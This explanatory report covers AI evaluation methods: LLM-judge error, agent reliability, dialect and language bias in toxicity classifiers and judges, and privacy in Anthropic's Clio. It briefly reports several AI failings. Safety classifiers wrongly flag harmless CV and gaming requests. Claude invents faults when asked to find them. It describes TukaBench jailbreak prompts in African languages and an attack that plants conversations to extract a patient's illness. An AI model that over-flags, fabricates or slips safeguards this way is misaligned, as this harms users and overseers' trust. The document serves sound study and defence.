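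Keller and colleagues also tested a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. The method can also distinguish cases like chatbots A and B. NIST's summary of the work describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about formal logic. On the table problems, the models' results varied less when a question was repeated, but more from one question to the next, than on the logic problems.

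These margins are unreliable if the questions are a poor sample of the wider class. If the pharmacists wrote only about painkillers, the interval does not apply to questions about insulin. The margins also do not account for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

### The Princeton proposal on reliability

A pharmacy could send the 20 questions that chatbot A fails to a pharmacist, but it can't know in advance which ones chatbot B will get wrong. Four researchers make a similar argument about agents in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want testers to measure reliability as well as accuracy. They use the word more broadly than "gives the same answer twice" and divide it into four parts:

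- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and software faults
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success rate
- safety, or how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They used few benchmarks, and newer models may be more reliable.

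According to the comment, the 800-2 draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement and add tests with altered prompts, data and faults. They also want testers to ask agents how confident they are, which the draft omits, and to report the worst outcomes beside the average. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone, so they want reports to state which use the results support.

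This would be expensive, because running each task five times in its original wording and in each of four others takes 25 runs instead of one. The Network acknowledges that outside testers often have little money but does not say which practices they should prioritise.

The proposal also depends on accurate grading. Suppose an agent is 95% confident on each of 100 tasks and solves 95 of them. If a faulty answer key marks ten of its correct solutions wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 85%, ten points below its confidence, and a well-calibrated agent looks overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, the customer-service test, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

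The comment describes a safety assessment in which an LLM judge read the transcripts, quoted any violations of set rules and rated their severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. The comment doesn't give the judge's error rate, so a tester would have to validate the method before using it.

### No pass mark for judges and nobody to enforce the advice

The Network doesn't set a minimum accuracy for a judge or a minimum number of human labels. A tester who found a kappa of 0.3 on 30 replies and one who found 0.8 on 3,000 could both report that they had compared their judge with people.

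The accuracy a judge needs depends on its job and on how common the behaviour is, so a single pass mark for all judges would be a mistake. But testers could set their own limit before they see the results, such as a maximum margin of error for the corrected failure rate. The Network describes fixing the research plan in advance as best practice but doesn't tell testers to include a limit for the judge.

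It also doesn't name anyone to check whether testers follow the advice. The 800-2 draft seems to have similar gaps. The Box Commons, which favours independent certification of AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft covers only internal and voluntary testing. It argues that certification would need defined pass marks, independent evaluators and a secure chain of custody for the evidence, and asks for guidance on when to repeat a test after a model changes. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be.

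The Box Commons reports that insurers already use test results to price liability cover for companies that operate AI agents. An insurer can ask to see the judge logs and human labels behind a score, but neither NIST's voluntary draft nor the Network's advice requires the tester to share them.

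## Unequal errors across dialects, languages and groups

Researchers have studied unequal errors between groups longest in toxicity classifiers, especially Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, where toxicity means rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion.

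Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later began using Perspective to score their language models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). In the usual test, a model continues a set of sentence openings, and the testers count a continuation as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which had used it to evaluate language models. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. An insult after that point in a chatbot's reply would not affect the score.

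### The 2019 studies of dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in African American English, scored 95%. African American English is a dialect common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do.

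To measure such errors on a larger scale, the researchers trained two classifiers of their own on tweets labelled by crowdworkers, about 25,000 in one collection and 100,000 in the other. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Each false-positive rate in the table is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier gave that label.

| Label | Dialect | False-positive rate | Overall accuracy |
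|---|---|---:|---:|
| Offensive (first classifier) | African American English | 46.3% | 94.3% |
| | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 87.5% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | African American English | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, where it classified 94.3% of tweets correctly, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in that dialect that lacked the offensive label. Both figures can be true only if at most about 12% of the African American English tweets lacked that label, so errors on nearly half of them had little effect on overall accuracy. Errors in the other direction favoured white-aligned English. Among tweets that people had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier missed 30.5% of those in white-aligned English and 4.2% of those in African American English.

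Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. One classifier called 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's. These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets and one group might really have been offensive more often. The researchers therefore also compared only tweets containing the same word, such as a common sexist insult, and found that the gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

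Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, about three quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the tweet answered yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who also saw its likely dialect and 30.1% for those who saw its author's likely race. The instructions for the last two groups also explained that some words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from that advice and how much from the information about dialect or race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

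The evidence on Perspective is weaker than the table might suggest. Its scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with the estimated probability of African American English in the two labelled collections. In two broader samples of tweets, the correlations with dialect or the author's race were only 0.06 and 0.04. Even when the correlation across all tweets is low, errors can be large on the few that contain particular words.

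Perspective also made errors with other groups. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite an early version of Perspective that rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure itself, but it didn't document who had labelled its training data or what instructions they had followed, so outsiders could measure such differences but not explain them.

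Developers can reduce the bias by training classifiers to disregard signs of dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a toxic-text classifier this way and substantially lowered its false-positive rate on African American English, with little loss of performance.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions, and announced only some of the changes. It needed retraining because slurs change and the old versions had known biases, but scores from different dates were no longer comparable. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test whose creators had scored the same text by 2020. The number of openings rated toxic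 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

The updates also distorted HELM, Stanford's public comparison of language models. HELM kept each model's score from when the model was added, so newer models could benefit from a more lenient version of Perspective. When the researchers rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models and 24 changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th to 23rd.

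The same kind of drift affects LLM judges. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever someone adds a new model to such a comparison, and rescoring every model if the set's scores have changed.

### Replacing Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, offers no direct help with migration and names no successor. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommends using general language models.

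Hartmann and colleagues find that no existing classifier has both a fixed version and a clearly stated definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind its "latest" label. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are more flexible because they apply a written policy that the user supplies, but two testers with different policies will get different scores.

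Until something better exists, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that anyone can download and keep. They also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can compare new tools with it after the shutdown. They caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors.

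A new classifier should also be independent of the models it scores. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and to test the finished models. If the filter removed harmless text in African American English, a model might learn to write less in that dialect, and Perspective would then give that model a better score.

### LLM judges in other languages

An LLM judge can follow a more detailed definition than a toxicity classifier, but it may handle some languages poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on LLM judges in a large archive of language-technology research. Only 33 used the judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. The survey describes a tendency to trust the judges too much, and most studies relied on a single judge.

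Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same answers in several languages, 25 in all. They treated each language as a separate rater and found an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3. This figure may overstate the inconsistency, because every answer was a correct reference answer and kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on one reading test and had a kappa of 0.14, but those figures imply that, on average, its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time.

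The inconsistency was more serious on mathematics questions. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that its verdicts on the same answer differed between two languages about one time in five. Because the test contained no wrong answers, it can't show whether the judges accept more mistakes in some languages than in others. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

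KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, does include bad answers, and needs no human labels. The software takes a good answer and damages it, for example by dropping sentences, changing numbers or padding it with repetition. It then shows the judge both versions in both orders, and the judge should choose the undamaged one. KC tested a small Qwen2.5 model:

| Language | Chose the undamaged answer (excluding ties) | Gave the same verdict in both orders |
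|---|---:|---:|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

These percentages come from 200 verdicts per language, but only ten original answers. If the ten Swahili answers were unusually hard to compare, the judge would look worse in Swahili than it is. The damage may also differ between languages, because one alteration removes capitalised words and similar names, and neither Hindi nor Arabic script has capital letters. KC combines accuracy, consistency and bias into a reliability score of 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili, a gap of 16.4 points rather than the 23 that the paper reports.

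Other studies compare judges with people. *TukaBench* (2026) tests whether prompts in African languages can get around a model's safeguards. On average, its judges agreed with human labels 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge decided whether a model's English and Swahili outputs had similar meanings, and agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time. In one disagreement, the judge called "they're still learning" and "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") similar, but the native speaker found the Swahili harsher.

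These differences between languages can reverse a conclusion about safety. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful in both English and Yoruba. A judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in each language, but catches 90% of the harmful ones in English and only 50% in Yoruba. The measured failure rate would be 10.8% in English and 6.8% in Yoruba, so the chatbot would appear safer in Yoruba because the judge misses more harmful replies in that language. The statistical corrections for an imperfect judge can remove this error, but only with separate human labels for each language.

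### Dialect in newer models

Dialect still causes errors in the models used to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to steer it towards answers people prefer. The reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in the mainstream English of white Americans. They also often gave the African American Language versions lower scores.

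A test that changes only a person's stated race can miss bias against their dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models portrayed African Americans positively when a text named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A tester who changes "a Black customer" to "a white customer" in a transcript might therefore see no change in a judge's scores, even if the judge marks down customers who write in African American English.

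### Equal false-positive rates or equal precision

Equal treatment has more than one definition. An evaluator has equal false-positive rates if it wrongly flags the same share of each group's harmless messages. It has equal precision if the same share of its flags is correct in each group. If violations are more common in one group than in the other, an evaluator that catches the same share of violations in both groups and wrongly flags some harmless messages can't meet both definitions.

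Suppose a monitor looks for abuse in 1,000 messages from each of two groups, with a sensitivity and precision of 80% for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive messages | 200 | 400 |
| Abusive messages flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 40 | 80 |
| All harmless messages | 800 | 600 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 13.3% |

Group B has twice as many false flags, spread over fewer harmless messages. In general:

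false-positive rate = sensitivity × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a monitor has the same sensitivity and precision for two groups, it must have a higher false-positive rate for the group with the higher base rate, unless it makes no false flags or catches nothing.

The monitor's owners could lower group B's false-positive rate to 5%, but then the groups would differ in precision or in the share of abuse caught. If the monitor still caught 80% of the abuse, group B would have 320 correct flags and 30 false ones, for a precision of 91.4%. Flags on group A would then be wrong more than twice as often as flags on group B. If the owners instead kept precision at 80%, 30 false flags would allow only 120 correct ones, so the monitor would catch just 30% of the abuse in group B. That could leave the group worse off, because much of the abuse may target its own members.

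Equal false-positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. In the table, a harmless message from group B is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one from group A, because other people in group B are abusive more often. If a flag can block the message or close an account, that difference is hard to justify to the person who wrote it. Sap and colleagues take this view. They apply a criterion called equality of opportunity and conclude that their classifiers' unequal false-positive rates indicate discrimination.

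The case for equal precision is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct whoever wrote the message. Otherwise, a moderator who trusts every flag equally will wrongly punish a larger share of the flagged people in one group. Equal precision makes most sense when a flag only sends a message to a human reviewer, since a false flag then mainly wastes the reviewer's time. Equal precision also takes less work to check, because staff need to label only flagged messages.

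Neither definition protects a group if the labels are biased against it. Suppose only 200 of the 400 group B messages labelled abusive really are, and the other 200 are harmless messages in a dialect that the labellers misread. If the monitor flags 80% of each kind, only 160 of its 400 flags are correct. Its true precision is then 40% and its true false-positive rate is 30%, compared with 80% and 13.3% when measured against the labels. The two groups' base rates would also be equal, which removes the apparent need to choose between the definitions. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average in each dialect, but acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

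Measuring the gap also requires many labelled messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 13.3%, a tester needs about 185 labelled harmless messages from each group. For rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, the tester needs about 4,300 from each group.

### The housing test

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, tried out NIST's draft guidance on its own test. It asked several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers and looked for racial bias and steering, the practice of guiding buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. A judge model scored the results.

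People also checked the raw data by hand. They found hallucinations, where a model invents facts, and faults in the prompt template, the standard text into which a program inserts each buyer's details. The automated scoring had missed both. The March 2026 letter from NFHA and its coalition to NIST doesn't describe or count the individual faults, name the models, or give their scores.

A template fault could invalidate such a test. If the program failed to insert the buyers' names, every model would receive the same request from an anonymous buyer. The recommendations for Black and white buyers would then be much the same, and a judge that compared them would find no discrimination. Anyone who read a few of the prompts would notice the missing names.

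NFHA also had to plan for losing access to its judge model, a risk the letter calls "endpoint volatility". If the provider withdraws the model, the test stops working, as happened to part of Sunkavalli's study of essay marking. A replacement judge might miss more steering, which would make the tested models seem less biased than they had the year before.

### The coalition's demands

The coalition wants NIST to include tests for two kinds of discrimination in the guidance. Disparate treatment means a system gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact means its results are worse for one group even if it treats identical requests the same way.

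The coalition asks for stricter standards in high-stakes uses such as housing, lending, criminal justice, employment and healthcare. These would include results for each protected group, documented human oversight and mandatory monitoring after release. It also wants testers to combine automated scoring with human review, adversarial testing and field trials, and to involve legal and compliance staff. It says NIST should recommend what to do when testing reveals harm, and help pay for public benchmarks that test for steering and for patterns like historical redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so changing the text would not be enough to make any of this compulsory.

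Testing for disparate impact requires sensitive data, because testers need to know which real users belong to which group, and a company may have good reasons not to record its customers' race or disability. Testing for disparate treatment depends much less on such data, because testers can invent buyers who differ only in race and compare the recommendations.

Testers can estimate group membership from indirect signs, but the estimates are poor. Sap and colleagues used dialect as a proxy for race, but its correlation with the race Twitter users reported was only 0.21. The estimates also create new records of sensitive information, some of which are wrong.

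More context could make a toxicity classifier fairer, for instance by showing whether a speaker is using a slur as an insult or reclaiming it. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that a system that uses information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation would hold more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk. In their own archive, they published Perspective's scores with record identifiers instead of the texts.

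However, an audit can rely on volunteers who report their group, so it doesn't need group labels for every user. One of the collections that Sap and colleagues used contained tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. Only 374 of them were African American, so an auditor who wanted reliable error rates for a smaller group would have to recruit its members specifically.

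## Summarising private conversations without reading them: Anthropic's Clio

A company that wants to know how its chatbot behaves in real use has to process the conversations of people who never volunteered to be studied, and who may have described an illness or pasted in a contract. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automated check on raw conversations and found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

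Clio is Anthropic's alternative to having staff read a sample of conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that users share sensitive information, that reading conversations can be distressing, and that no team could get through the millions of messages people send each day. With Clio, language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

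### From one conversation to a group

Suppose a woman asks Claude how to tell her employer, a dental practice in Leeds, that she needs time off for chemotherapy. Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A program counts the messages, and a small model answers set questions, such as which language the user wrote in and what she wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, so its answer might be "The user asked for help requesting medical leave".

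Next, Clio groups similar conversations. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. The woman's request would probably end up in a group with other requests about sick leave.

Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A limit on conversations alone isn't enough because one person could have a hundred conversations about the same illness. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret, since spammers could use it to work out how much they could send without forming a visible group.

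For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 of the group's answers and 50 similar ones from outside the group. The model then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private details. A language model acting as an auditor rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio deletes descriptions rated 1 or 2 but accepts those rated 3, which can include details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

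Analysts see only the titles, descriptions and statistics, arranged in a map or a tree. They might learn that 0.2% of conversations were about medical leave and that these were more common in one language than another. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### Does Clio find the right topics?

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio sorted them into small groups and assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

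Clio was 84% accurate on another 19,488 synthetic conversations, which covered subjects such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating. The researchers attributed some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the test conversations it wrote. Both tests were easier than real use because Clio received the list of correct topics for the final step. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out part of a long conversation.

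Anthropic has also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers compared its average rating for each group of conversations with the share of that group the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct after finding a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. Some of the apparent classifier errors may therefore be the model's mistakes.

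### How much private information remains

The auditor also measured how much private information remained after each stage:

| Text | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---:|
| Raw conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Descriptions of groups | 0% |

Every group description got a 4 or a 5, but the sample was small. The paper's text gives it as 5,000 conversations, though its table of runs lists 25,000. If groups averaged 100 conversations, the figure used in the paper's cost estimates, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

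These figures also depend on the auditor's accuracy. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but its 2% error rate is higher than the share of summaries it flagged (1.5%). Those flags could all be false alarms, or it could have missed other leaks. The researchers made the private test examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions, so the test doesn't show that the auditor can spot a person who is recognisable from a combination of ordinary facts.

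### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort messages into categories chosen in advance, rather than describing them in free text. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. Software removed identifying details before classification, and nobody on the research team saw a message. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up about 80% of use, Gizmodo reports.

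*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a pipeline of five classifiers with up to 333 labels each. OpenAI published the results only in aggregates of 100 users. Fixed categories leave less room for leaks than Clio's descriptions, because a label such as "writing" can't contain a patient's name. Labels can still single people out, because a conversation may have a rare combination of them.

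Fixed categories also show only what somebody thought to list. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. A category called "writing" would have hidden that network.

In both systems, researchers can't read the conversations to check the results. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* warns that the classifiers can make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations. The study also left out business accounts, logged-out users and people under 18.

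### Outside researchers use Clio

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, defined as those that affect other people or are hard to undo. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whereas Clio's published 2024 results covered only the Claude.ai chatbot.

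The researchers received group descriptions and counts but no conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff read every description before the researchers received them, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% in each study. For example, they withheld details of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Badly worded questions were hard to detect because nobody could compare the categories with the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected a faulty prompt.

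Claude also tends to find whatever a question asks for. If asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault even when there was none, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group. Anthropic therefore advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. To correct a classifier's errors, people would still have to read and label a sample of the same conversations.

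Anthropic may also combine an interview participant's answers with privacy-preserving summaries of that person's use of Claude, under its terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026.

### Why a filter gives no guarantee

Most of Clio's protections depend on a language model following an instruction. A model that usually omits names may include one when summarising an unusual conversation, and a model that replaces it may make different mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are difficult for a system that writes free text, so they relied on several layers of protection and on tests.

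The minimum group size doesn't depend on a model, but it can also fail to protect privacy. Suppose Clio publishes a group of 100 conversations and reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. Clio hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic, which gives this example, counts this inference as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group. A large group can also reveal something about all its members. An outsider who knows that a colleague's conversation is in a group of 500 about chemotherapy also knows that the conversation was about chemotherapy.

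Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output barely changes if one person's data are removed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to chatbot conversations, treating each conversation as one record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

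A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for cases outside the main bound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the published output mentions chemotherapy when the woman's conversation is not in the data. With ε = 0.1, including her conversation can raise that chance to at most about 11%. With ε = 1, the bound is about 27%. With ε = 5, it is above 100%, so it does not limit the chance in this case.

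The guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a person has written. If the woman had ten conversations about her illness, the ε for removing all of them would be ten times as large.

### Summaries made from noisy counts

Urania, developed at Google, achieves this guarantee by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final summaries. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the conversations into embeddings and finds the centres of the groups with a version of k-means that adds random noise.
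2. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. Another model writes a summary of each group from its most frequent keywords alone.

Even if the model in the third step did not follow its instructions, it could affect only five counts per conversation, and the noise is large enough to hide that. With ε = 1 for this step, the noise typically changes each count by about five, so a keyword chosen for 100 conversations would still stand out, but one chosen for two would be indistinguishable from noise. The total ε for the whole procedure is the sum of the values for the centres, sizes and keywords.

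Urania's privacy protection makes its summaries less detailed. A summary can describe a new kind of fraud only if the list contains suitable keywords, and choosing keywords from private conversations requires its own privacy protection. Noise can also let a group with no conversations pass the size limit, and Urania then gives it random keywords. Liu and colleagues consider the balance between detail and privacy effective. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, report that Urania loses a substantial amount of useful information, including topic coverage, even with weak privacy settings.

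### The 2026 leakage tests

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn a person's illness from Clio's descriptions. They used invented patients and ran local copies of Clio instead of Anthropic's live system. Each run added one patient's conversation to 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The simulated attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. It tried to identify the patient's disease from a list.

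A language model guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. In the table, the attacker either guesses when Clio's descriptions reveal no disease or answers only when they name one.

| Models used in Clio | Correct, with guesses | Answered without guessing | Correct among those answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
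| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports success in up to 65% of cases, a result obtained with Qwen. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the descriptions revealed the disease for 17 of 100 patients. A stronger attack that used a language model to interpret the descriptions reached 39% with Claude, though that figure can include correct guesses.

Leaks became rarer as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the disease leaked for 26% of patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000, so some patients were still exposed even at the largest size tested. Anthropic's outside studies used about 250,000 conversations each.

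Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's auditor on 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top rating of 5. Replacing the auditor with a more powerful model made no difference. The auditor's reasons included that the descriptions contained no names and that many people share the same age and gender. That is a fair reading of Clio's rubric, since thousands of people may fit such a description, but someone who already knows the patient's age and symptoms can recognise her. The auditor's 98% accuracy was measured on a test with more obvious kinds of private information.

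The researchers also ran their attack against Urania, with δ = 0.00001. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. With Qwen, it stayed at 100% at ε = 50 and fell to 51% at ε = 25. The noise sometimes made Urania name a disease that nobody in the group had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer rely on Urania's output. These results show only how Urania did against this attack, because even at ε = 25, e^ε is about 72 billion and the formal guarantee is practically worthless. A meaningful guarantee would need more noise and lose more detail.

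### Is the attack realistic?

Anthropic told the researchers that it acknowledged the overall risk and was exploring defences such as better filters and restricted access. In its published threat model, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "extremely difficult in practice". It reveals the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them. The conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, meet the minimum group sizes and get past human review.

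Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations. They also tested a version of the attack designed to look harmless to reviewers, although no human reviewers took part. With Claude models, this version worked on 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the ordinary version.

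Anthropic's strongest argument is random sampling. Suppose a study uses one conversation in 200. An attacker can compensate by planting 200 times as many conversations, but the target's own conversation still has only a 0.5% chance of being in the data. Sampling therefore makes it hard to expose a chosen person, but it gives less protection against an attacker who targets thousands of people and is satisfied with exposing a few.

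Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions that Anthropic planned to publish, but couldn't. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because its description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence about the privacy of those descriptions, but it doesn't address the CLIOPATRA results, because the auditors didn't test what would happen if someone planted conversations before a study.

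### Research and enforcement

Anthropic also uses Clio, with some of the protections removed, to find people who break its rules. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these safety runs omit the minimum group sizes and the auditor, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises automatic anonymisation when it uses Clio for research or aggregate analysis.

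The search-engine spam shows why Anthropic wants to trace accounts. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, and the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts. Anthropic then had to know which accounts to close. Differential privacy would prevent this if it protected whole accounts, because the output would have to be nearly the same with or without any one account. Minimum group sizes would also hide a small group planning something serious, although Clio is poorly suited to finding a single dangerous conversation anyway.

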